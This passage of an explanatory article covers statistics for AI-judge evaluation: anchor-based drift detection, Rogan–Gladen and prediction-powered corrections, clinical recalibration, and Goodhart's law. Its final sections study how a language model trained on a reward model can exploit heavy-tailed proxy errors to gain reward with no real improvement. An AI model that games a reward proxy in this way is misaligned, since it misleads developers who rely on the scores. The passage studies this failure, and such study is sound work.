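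Suppose the baseline is 0.5, λ is always 1, and the gap for each anchor is either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.1 or 0.9, which averages 1, so the bet is fair. Now suppose the judge starts scoring every answer 0.1 lower. The rescaled gap falls by 0.05, and the multipliers become 1.15 and 0.95. Two anchors, one with each multiplier, together increase the gambler's wealth by about 9 per cent, so it typically grows a hundredfold after about 104 anchors. With one anchor for every five ordinary answers, that takes about 520 ordinary answers.

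A large wealth is evidence of change because a gambler who makes only fair bets rarely gets rich. Suppose many gamblers each start with 1, make only fair bets, and stop on reaching 100. Their average wealth at any fixed time is still 1, including those who have stopped. If more than 1 per cent of them had reached 100, the average would be above 1, since nobody has less than zero. So the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the game lasts. The mathematician Jean Ville published this result in 1939.

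Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because the developer can check the gambler's wealth after every anchor and stop at any point without raising the chance of a false alarm above the limit. In one of Li's datasets, people had rated each answer on five qualities. Li ran ten bets, one in each direction for each quality, and raised the alarm when any of them reached 100. The chance of a false alarm across all ten bets was therefore at most 10 per cent.

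An ordinary significance test gives no such guarantee when it is repeated. Each time a new anchor arrived, Li ran a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, on the most recent anchors at the 5 per cent level. The z-test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed, as often as 27 independent tests would, compared with 3 per cent for the betting test.

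Li describes the repeated z-test as common practice in industry, but it is easy to outperform. Li set the threshold for the Page–Hinkley test, a classical method for detecting changes, using 60 streams without drift. It did better than the z-test, raising false alarms in 8 per cent of streams, but it detected a subtle change in the judge in only 8 per cent of runs, compared with 97 per cent for the betting test.

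### Telling a changed judge from a worse product

Alongside the anchors, a second monitor checks the judge's scores for the chatbot's new answers and sounds a product alarm if they fall too far. Li's attribution rule combines the two alarms. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a set number of answers after the product alarm, which Li calls the guard window, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If the product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm still hasn't by the end of the guard window, the verdict is that the product has got worse.

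The wait is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers. If the product alarm sounds long before the anchor alarm, the rule attributes the drop to the product even though the judge caused it. More anchors or a longer guard window make this error less likely, but checking more of the new answers makes it more likely because the product alarm then sounds sooner.

Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 answers in which something changed after the first 300. In one test, the judge switched from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised the average score for most qualities by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one check for every five answers, the monitor reported a changed judge in all 60 runs. Li's comparison of methods gives a figure of 97 per cent, which seems to leave out early alarms, so two of the 60 alarms probably came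 before the switch. With 50 anchors and one check for every twenty answers, the monitor detected the switch in only 4 of the 60 runs.

The rule never misclassified this switch as a decline in the product, but the test was easy because the product alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. For a harder test, Li kept the same model and told it to give the top mark only to flawless work and to choose the lower mark when unsure between two. In half of the 120 runs, the product got worse at the same time.

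With a guard window of 50 answers, the rule wrongly identified the product as the only cause in 29 of the 120 runs. With a window of 300, it made this error in 10 runs and correctly identified a changed judge in the other 110. In a second dataset, made up of summaries, the strict instructions lowered the scores more, and the rule was right in all 120 runs with the longer window.

When both the judge and the product have changed, "judge" is the correct verdict under Li's rule, because scores from a changed judge don't reliably show what happened to the product. The developer still has to find out whether the product got worse. When only the product changed, the monitor missed the decline in 19 of 60 runs with the chatbot answers and 4 of 60 with the summaries.

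The anchors cost about a fifth as much as having the judge score every new answer. Li uses one pool of anchors for all topics, which makes it harder to detect when the judge has changed on only one topic, such as programming.

### A fixed judge that meets new cases

An unchanged judge can agree less with the intended human standard when the cases change, which *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) calls judge drift. For example, the judge's scores may be accurate for the usual questions but poor for a new kind of customer or request. Of the four sources of drift, this is a change in the relation between proxy and target, since the instrument stays the same.

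Frozen anchors can't detect error that grows because the mix of complaints has changed. Suppose a judge scores answers to ordinary complaints accurately but scores answers to complaints in dialect 0.2 too low. If dialect complaints grow from 5 to 50 per cent of the total, the judge's average error grows from −0.01 to −0.10. The anchors are still the same complaints, so their scores don't change. The fall in product scores may then set off the product alarm but not the anchor alarm, and anyone following Li's rule would wrongly conclude that the product has got worse, although customers are getting answers as good as ever.

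The developer needs people to rate some of the new cases to notice the problem. Kleinkop and colleagues built a system that compares the judge's scores with human ratings as the ratings arrive, and revises the judge's instructions on a schedule or when recent errors become too large. In their experiments with German and English customer-service conversations, every case had human ratings immediately, but they acknowledge that real feedback is scarcer, slower and less consistent.

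New ratings and frozen anchors complement each other. The table shows what would happen if only one thing changed and the judge were equally accurate on good and bad answers.

| What has changed | Judge's average score for new answers | Judge minus human, frozen anchors | Judge minus human, newly rated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product gets worse | Falls | No change | No change |
| The judge becomes harsher | Falls | Falls | Falls |
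| An unchanged judge meets cases it underrates | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Human raters become more generous | No change | No change | Falls |

Each row has a different pattern, so a developer with all three measurements can tell these changes apart. This is harder when several things change at once. If the product improves while an unchanged judge is given cases that it scores too low, the average score may stay the same, and the result looks as if the human raters had become more generous.

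The developer can check the raters by asking them to re-rate some of the anchors without seeing the old ratings. Li also recommends updating the anchors' ratings from time to time, in case people's standards have changed. But if today's raters give the same answers lower ratings than earlier raters did, they may be stricter, or they may be noticing mistakes the earlier raters missed.

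## Correcting a reading, and when correction makes it worse

A developer who knows that a judge is too generous, or a researcher who knows that a questionnaire is noisy, can try to correct the results. The simplest correction is like subtracting 1.2 kg from the bathroom scale's display. Statisticians have other corrections for slopes, percentages and probabilities, and most rely on an estimate of how the instrument errs. If that estimate is wrong, the corrected result can be further from the truth than the raw one.

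### Dividing a slope by the reliability

Classical error multiplies a slope by the reliability of the readings. Regression calibration reverses this by dividing the estimated slope by the reliability.

Researchers can estimate the reliability without a better instrument if they repeat the measurement. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, used the records of pregnant women whose blood pressure midwives had measured every half hour. Going by one reading per woman, an extra 10 mmHg went with 1.18 µmol/L more creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Four readings per woman showed how much one woman's readings varied, which put the reliability of a single reading at about 0.6. The corrected slope was 2.04. (Dividing by exactly 0.6 would give 1.97, so the unrounded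 reliability was slightly lower.)

The 95 per cent interval also widened, from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23. Dividing a slope by 0.6 increases its uncertainty by at least the same proportion, so the correction can't turn weak evidence of an effect into strong evidence.

The four readings came from a single two-hour period. If being in a clinic raises some women's blood pressure more than others', all four readings of a woman share that error, so their reliability as a measure of her usual blood pressure is below 0.6 and the correction is too small. One precaution is to repeat the correction with several reliability values. A reliability of 0.7 would give a slope of 1.69, and 0.5 would give 2.36. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends such sensitivity analyses whenever researchers rely on an imperfect reference.

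Regression calibration also assumes that the error is unrelated to the outcome. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) shows what can happen when the two are related. It used MRI scans of visceral fat, the fat around the organs, from 648 people in the Dutch town of Leiderdorp. Insulin resistance was 27 per cent higher for each additional standard deviation of visceral fat. With waist circumference as a proxy, the figure was 30 per cent.

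Nab and colleagues then repeatedly pretended that only 260 randomly chosen people had been scanned. They used those scans to estimate the relation between waist and visceral fat, and to correct the waist result. The corrected figure averaged 67 per cent, with an interval from 24 to 126. A likely reason for the high figure is that waist size also reflects fat under the skin, which has its own association with insulin resistance. In the raw figure, this extra association roughly offset the weakening caused by measurement error, but the correction removed only the weakening. Analysing the 260 scans alone, without waist measurements, gave 26 per cent.

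### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Percentages need a different correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published one in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose 70 per cent of a chatbot's answers are good. The judge accepts 90 per cent of good answers (its sensitivity is 0.9) and rejects 70 per cent of bad ones (its specificity is 0.7). The share it accepts is

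score = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

which is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.72 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.42/0.6 = 0.70.

The raw score of 0.72 is close to the truth only because the judge's two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. The judge overrates poor chatbots and underrates very good ones. If 30 per cent of the answers were good, it would accept 48 per cent, and if 95 per cent were good, it would accept 87 per cent. The formula's denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.6 for this judge, so the judge shrinks any difference between two chatbots to 0.6 of its true size.

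Lee and colleagues tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. They used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to estimate how often people preferred each of six models, and measured the judge's error rates against human votes on a random 10 per cent of the comparisons. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate in 95 to 99 per cent of the splits, depending on the model.

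### How a low J magnifies mistakes

Now suppose the developer believes the judge's specificity is 0.7 when it is 0.6. The judge accepts 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 of the answers, and the formula returns 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 instead of 0.70.

The same mistake does more damage with a weak judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the judge accepts 54 per cent of the answers and the formula correctly returns 0.14/0.2 = 0.70. If the specificity is really 0.5 but the formula still assumes 0.6, the judge accepts 57 per cent and the formula returns 0.17/0.2 = 0.85. The corrected score is then 0.15 too high, a larger error than that of the raw score, which was 0.13 too low.

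To see why, suppose the developer overstates the specificity by s and the sensitivity by v. The judge then accepts (1 − true share) × s more answers than the developer expects because it lets through more bad ones, and true share × v fewer because it rejects more good ones. The formula divides this discrepancy by J:

error after correction = ((1 − true share) × s − true share × v) / J

With s = 0.1 and v = 0, the error is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05 for the better judge and 0.03/0.2 = 0.15 for the weak one. A mistake about sensitivity matters more in this example because most of the answers are good. If the developer overstates the weak judge's sensitivity by 0.1, the error is −0.07/0.2 = −0.35, so a chatbot that gives 70 per cent good answers appears to give 35 per cent.

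Chance errors grow in the same way. Even when the developer has measured the error rates on the right cases, a limited number of human labels leaves those rates uncertain, and the formula divides that uncertainty by J as well.

### A few trusted labels and many cheap scores

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't require anyone to estimate sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning model. The estimate is

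judge's average on many answers − average of (judge − human) on the labelled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 72 per cent of 10,000 answers. People accept 71 per cent of another 200, picked at random from the same source, and the judge accepts 74 per cent of them. The judge's rate was 3 points too high on these 200, so the corrected estimate is 72 − 3 = 69 per cent.

This works without any assumption about why or how the judge errs. But a bad judge's errors vary a lot from answer to answer, so their average over 200 answers is imprecise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the result can then be less precise than the human labels alone, and adds a weight λ to deal with this:

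human average + λ × (judge's average on many answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, since 71 + (72 − 74) is 69, and with λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge's scores. PPI++ chooses λ from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. The best λ is about 0.6 for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and about 0.2 for the weak judge.

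*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to a chatbot that gives good answers 70 per cent of the time, assuming 200 randomly chosen human labels and a practically unlimited number of judge scores.

| Method | Standard error, judge with 0.9 and 0.7 | Standard error, judge with 0.6 and 0.6 |
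|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| PPI | 0.028 | 0.043 |
| PPI++ | 0.026 | 0.032 |

With either judge, a developer who uses the 200 labels for a Rogan–Gladen correction gets a less precise estimate than one who averages the labels. Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that no standard method can beat PPI++ for yes-or-no judgements.

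The difference was large in their own test on Chatbot Arena, where they corrected two judges using people's votes on about 40 to 50 comparisons per pair of models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90 per cent intervals were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++.

Lee and colleagues also asked when a Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than the human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers needs a J of at least 0.71, which means being right about 85 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the correction is better only if about half of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on a different benchmark, AlpacaEval.

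PPI++ is safer, but the developer has to estimate λ, which also introduces some error. As a rule of thumb, *No Free Lunch* (2025) says the judge's scores help only if their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2), where n is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.10 for 200 labels and 0.35 for 20. The weak judge in the table has a correlation of 0.18, so its scores would help very slightly with 200 labels and make the estimate worse with 20.

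With Rogan–Gladen, labels collected for one chatbot can sometimes be reused for another. Suppose the 200 labelled answers come from an older chatbot, and only half of them were good. The judge, with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, accepted 60 per cent of them, so PPI estimates that its scores are 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from the new chatbot's score of 0.72 gives 0.62, but the true rate is 0.70. Rogan–Gladen still gives 0.70, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

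Lee and colleagues therefore recommend Rogan–Gladen when the share of good answers may change, and Chen and colleagues recommend PPI++ when the labels are a random sample of the cases in question. These recommendations don't conflict, but the first depends on the judge having the same error rate on good answers for every chatbot, and likewise on bad answers.

### One calibration for two models

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether developers can rely on that. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning behind each answer, with the final choice removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark has an answer key, so Fiedler could compare every estimate with the true accuracy. Fiedler used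 a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

In biology, Gemma 3 answered 76.6 per cent of the test questions correctly and Qwen 71.8 per cent, so the true difference was +0.048 in Gemma's favour. The table shows the result of applying each method to the judges' scores. "Shared" means Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them for both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with an established one.

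| Estimated difference in biology (truth: +0.048) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −0.127 | −0.115 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −0.330 | −0.218 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.002 | −0.066 |
| PPI++, separate, as many labels as shared | +0.149 | +0.137 |
| PPI++, separate, twice as many labels | +0.142 | +0.133 |

Both judges wrongly put Qwen ahead, and the shared calibration roughly doubled or tripled Qwen's apparent lead. The 95 per cent intervals for the corrected differences were entirely below zero, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong conclusion.

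When two models share error rates, specificity cancels out of the formula for their difference, so the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. For Mistral Large, that is −0.127/0.38, or about −0.33. Since J is positive for any judge better than chance, this correction can never change which model scores higher. If the raw scores rank the models in the wrong order, the correction widens the gap in the wrong direction.

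The raw order was wrong because the judges' error rates differed between the two models. On the calibration questions, Mistral Large accepted 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's. Using Qwen's rates for Gemma overstates the judge's sensitivity by 0.24 and its specificity by 0.05. According to the error formula, these two errors alone make Gemma's estimated accuracy about 0.46 too low. Fiedler's corrected estimate for Gemma was 24 per cent, while its true accuracy was 77 per cent.

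Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen calibration removed the false confidence, but the result was almost uninformative. Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ gave the right sign, even with no more labels in total than the shared calibration used. But its estimates were almost three times the true difference, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler drew the calibration questions at random, so PPI++ should be about right on average over many draws, and an unlucky draw may explain the overshoot. All four estimates depend on the same draw, so their agreement is only weak evidence of another cause.

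Switching to PPI++ while still sharing the calibration wouldn't have helped, because, as Fiedler shows, PPI++ then becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator. If a judge shrinks every difference to J times its true size, any method that recovers the difference from the scores alone has to divide by J.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a comparison. In biology this would have given a clear warning, since the judges' J was 0.29 and 0.35 lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. In mathematics it would not have, because the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. Yet the shared calibration estimated differences of −0.089 and −0.057 there, again with intervals entirely below zero, when the true difference was +0.003. PPI++ gave estimates between −0.004 and −0.009. The check also requires labels for both models, which uses up much of the saving from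 sharing a calibration.

Raw scores can also be right by luck. On the law questions Fiedler tested, the true difference between the two models was +0.026. The raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, gave +0.025, because it had overrated both models by about the same amount. The shared correction moved the estimate to +0.126, although with a very wide interval.

### Updating predicted probabilities

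When a clinical risk model's predictions drift, its maintainers can correct the calibration intercept alone, correct both the intercept and the slope, or refit the model. Refitting re-estimates every weight from new data, so it can repair structural drift and include new predictors, but it needs far more data than either correction.

Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, used simulations to compare intercept updates, refits and Bayesian updating, which starts from the old weights and adjusts them gradually as new data arrive. In these survival models, the baseline rate of events takes the place of the intercept. Each simulation began with a model based on 10,000 people, and they updated it every three months for a year.

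In one scenario, nothing drifted and 5 per cent of people had the event each year. All the updated models ended up less well calibrated than the model that was never updated, though they ranked patients about equally well.

A rough calculation shows why. The original model was fitted to a year of data with about 500 events, so its baseline rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√500, or 4.5 per cent. Three months of data on 10,000 people contain about 125 events, so the relative standard error is about 9 per cent. If the true rate hasn't changed, replacing the first estimate with the second discards good information.

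When the yearly rate gradually fell from 5 to 2 per cent or rose to 8 per cent, every kind of update improved calibration, and updating each quarter worked better than updating once. When a new treatment was introduced, updating the intercept was no longer enough. In the simulations with new patients every month, intercept updates left calibration intercepts of about −0.3, while refitting and Bayesian updating brought them close to 0.

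Refitting was harder when the treatment went first to older people and those with a particular illness, because few people with the illness had both received the treatment and had an event. In one version of the simulation, a refit was possible in only 5 to 32 per cent of the datasets, depending on the quarter. Bayesian updating worked better, but a single update on a million real patient records took 12 to 24 hours.

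No method was consistently best on those records, which came from British general practices during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tanner and colleagues updated a model of the risk of dying from COVID-19 with data from August to October 2020 and tested it on the following three months, when the winter wave arrived. After the intercept update, the calibration intercept was 3.16, meaning roughly 24 times as many people died as the model predicted. Without the update it was 0.56, or about 1.8 times as many. The update had adjusted the model to the quiet period before the wave. The refitted and Bayesian models had intercepts near zero, probably because they could take regional infection rates into account. In the next period, however, the original model had the best intercept.

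Tests for drift can help decide when an update is worthwhile, but even a correctly detected change may not last.

### Recalibrating to labels that contain errors

These updates treat the recorded outcomes as true, which is reasonable for deaths. But many models predict something that people must judge, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Suppose annotators mislabel 20 per cent of positive cases and 20 per cent of negative cases. They would then label 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 per cent of cases with a true risk of 10 per cent as positive, and 74 per cent of those with a true risk of 90 per cent. Recalibrating a perfect model to these labels would change its predictions from 10 to 26 per cent and from 90 to 74 per cent.

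Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, measured this effect on four datasets, including one for predicting income. They trained models on the original labels and simulated two to four annotators who made mistakes. They recalibrated the models to the annotators' average answer using three standard methods, one equivalent to the slope update described above. They then measured the calibration error against the original labels, as the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

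On the income data, the error was 6.6 percentage points before recalibration and between 9.2 and 12.3 afterwards. Across the four datasets and three methods, recalibrating to the annotators' average made calibration worse in 11 of 12 cases and hardly changed it in the twelfth.

Hanada and Futami propose correcting each label before using it:

corrected label = (label − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

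where a label is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, so the denominator is the annotator's J, and this is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single label. In the example with 20 per cent errors, a positive label becomes 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and a negative one −0.33. These values are odd individually, but among the cases with a true risk of 10 per cent they average 0.26 × 1.33 − 0.74 × 0.33 = 0.10. On the income data, the corrected labels brought the calibration error down to between 0.8 and 3.0 points. They improved calibration in 11 of the 12 cases and worsened it in one.

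Hanada and Futami inferred the annotators' error rates from how often the annotators agreed, because they had no true labels to compare against. Their methods build on those of Hui and Walter and of Dawid and Skene, and require annotators to make their mistakes independently. The simulated annotators did so by design.

Another test used photographs that three people had each labelled, with the labels reduced to animal or vehicle. Nothing guaranteed that their errors were independent. Recalibrating to people's average answer reduced the calibration error against those answers from 2.8 to 0.5 points, but increased it against the dataset's reference labels. Using corrected labels instead raised the error against people's answers to 4.3 points and lowered it against the reference labels. A developer who had only the annotators' answers and took them at face value would have wrongly chosen the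 version calibrated to their average.

The correction makes sense only if the annotators are making mistakes, and not if they disagree because the question has no single right answer.

### Trusted labels from the cases at hand

All these corrections need information that the readings don't contain. The safest source is a set of trusted measurements of the target, taken on the cases the correction is meant for. In Fiedler's study, the labels were perfectly accurate, but they were for Qwen's answers, and the correction was meant for a different model. An assumption can replace such measurements, for example that a judge treats all models alike or that annotators err independently, but checking the assumption usually requires trusted labels.

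A correction also depends on how the validation cases are chosen. When Nab and colleagues gave scans only to the 130 people with the largest waists and the 130 with the smallest, the estimated association between visceral fat and insulin resistance was 18 per cent instead of 27. With 260 randomly chosen scans, it had been 26. Choosing extreme cases distorts the result if waist size is related to insulin resistance in other ways, though it can look efficient because it shows the relation between waist and visceral fat more clearly. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* says a correction can plausibly be applied to a whole study when the validation sample is a random part of that study. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists versions of PPI for labels that weren't collected at random, but these have to account for how the cases were chosen.

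Labelling a random sample of 100 answers is often practical. If 70 per cent of the answers are good, the average of the 100 labels has a standard error of about 0.05. That is too imprecise to distinguish two similar chatbots, but precise enough to show that a corrected score of 0.24 is wrong when the true value is 0.77.

The labels also have to measure the target. Lee and colleagues define the true share of good answers as the share people would accept, and PPI estimates the same quantity. If those people accept an AI agent's hidden failures, even a perfectly executed correction will count those failures as good.

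## What happens when a proxy is selected or optimized

An AI judge can mislead a developer who uses it to select answers, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Suppose the judge scores 1,000 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The judge hasn't drifted, the human reference hasn't changed, and the judge's errors may average zero over the 1,000 answers. But the top answer usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrated it. Anchor sets can't reveal this problem because the judge would still give every anchor the same score as before.

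In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both statements are about the measure failing, which often happens without the hidden target getting worse.

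Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure. Selection alone can cause the first two, regressional and extremal failure. In regressional failure, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In extremal failure, selection leads to unusual cases, where the proxy and target are related differently than in the ordinary cases observed before. Causal failure occurs when an intervention changes the relation between proxy and target, and adversarial failure occurs when someone with other goals exploits the proxy.

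### The error in the winning score

The regressional kind follows from the model of classical error, X = T + e. Let T and e be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about

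3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58

The reliability of the scores is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so the winner's T averages 2.29, half of its average score. The other half is error, although the error averages zero over all 1,000 answers. If the developer could select on T directly, the winner's T would average 3.24.

Selecting from more answers increases both the error and the gain. The highest-scoring of 10,000 answers has an average score of 5.45 and an average T of 2.72. As long as T and the error are normally distributed and independent, the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to treat its score as an accurate estimate of T.

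### The optimizer's curse

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the optimizer's curse. According to *Valuing Winners* (2026), they showed that estimates of the selected alternatives are systematically too high, even if each estimate would be right on average without selection. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the averages. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a company that picks the project with the highest estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average.

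The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average of all the alternatives before comparing them. In the example with 1,000 answers, this means halving the winning score. When some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking can also change which alternative is chosen. If the average is 0, an estimate of 3 with a reliability of 0.2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with a reliability of 0.8 shrinks only to 1.6 and now ranks first.

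Shrinking works only if the model of the error is right. A developer who thinks the judge's reliability is 0.8 when it is 0.5 will expect the winning answer to have a T of 3.67 instead of 2.29.

Companies that test many changes to a product and launch the most successful ones face the same difficulty. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) warn that shrinkage is sensitive to the assumed distribution of true effects, and arguably more so after selection. They developed a method that adjusts the shrinkage to each experiment. In a later version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method reduced bias and gave more accurate intervals than existing methods, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The best correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* distinguishes estimating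 what the selected alternative is worth from minimizing regret, the loss from not having picked the best one.

### Why the tails matter

Selecting for a high score does less harm when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors are rare. An error of 4.6 standard deviations occurs about once in 500,000 answers, so an answer that scores 4.6 almost certainly has a good T as well.

Suppose a second judge scores 999 out of 1,000 answers exactly right. A bug adds between a thousand and a million points to the remaining answer's score, regardless of its quality. The table compares the winners.

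| Answers to choose from | Average T of winner, normal errors | Average T of winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The second judge is better for choosing among 100 answers, but with 10,000 answers the bug almost always affects at least one. The answer with the largest added score then wins, and on average it is no better than an answer picked at random. A developer who checks this judge on 100 labelled answers has a 90 per cent chance of finding no errors.

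A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. One example is a power law, where the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates how the correlation between X and T changes among the top scorers as selection becomes stricter. If the error is independent of T and both are normal, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If T lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative.

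This happens because the average amount by which a power-law error exceeds a large threshold, when it does exceed it, is proportional to the threshold. A poor answer needs a larger error than a good one to get into the top group, so the poor answers that get in tend to score higher than the good ones.

For this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective a developer can safely be. If the proxy and the target have a correlation of 0.9, the developer shouldn't select fewer than about the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

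These limits are far less strict when T can also take extreme values. In one of their examples where T and the error both follow power laws, the decline begins only when someone selects about the top one in four million. If T has the heavier tail, the correlation among the top scorers approaches 1, and stricter selection works better and better.

If the error is independent of T, selection is no worse on average than picking at random, even when the correlation among the top scorers is negative. This is because a better answer is at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Selection can do worse than random only if the error depends on T. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every T, but has the heaviest tails for the worst answers. As selection becomes stricter, the average T of the selected answers falls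 without limit.

### Why staying close to the starting model may not help

Developers who train a language model to score highly on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because they expect the reward model to be reasonably accurate for outputs like the starting model's. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, they take the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one and average the logarithm of this ratio over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

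Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with a probability of 1/t³. An error above 100 then occurs once in a million outputs. A new model that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time gains at least 1 point of reward on average, at a distance of 0.08 nats from the original model. A model that produces errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 outputs also gains at least 1 point on average, at a distance of only 0.002 nats.

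A model could gain any amount of reward at almost no distance by producing ever larger errors ever more rarely. Its answers would be no better, since nearly all of them would be unchanged. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same two strategies would require distances of about 50 and 5,000 nats, so the penalty would rule them out.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and T are light-tailed and independent, and T has no upper limit, then T grows without limit as the penalty weakens. With heavy tails, they showed that models with a high reward and no improvement in T exist, but they did not show that training would find them.

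Light tails alone aren't enough, however. In another of their examples, T is normal, and the error is also normal and averages zero, but it affects only mediocre answers, those with a T between −1 and 1. The judge scores all others exactly right. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors, so extreme selection never yields an average T above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but selection still favours the better answers within that range, so it should be 1.)

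They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring thousands of texts. Scores for text written by a language model looked roughly normal, but one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1 per cent of the time would gain only about 0.02 points at a distance of 13 nats. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and each score combines T and the error, so the tests didn't measure the error separately.

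### Outside the range where the proxy was fitted

The extremal kind of failure doesn't require any random error. Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words:

T = 10L − L²

A developer fits a proxy to answers of 100 to 300 words and gets the straight line

X = 6L + 4

Within that range, the proxy is never off by more than 1 point. At 300 words, for example, X is 22 and T is 21. But the proxy rises with every extra word, so a system that optimizes it will write longer answers. At 500 words, T reaches its maximum of 25, while X is 34. At 1,000 words, X is 64 and T is 0.

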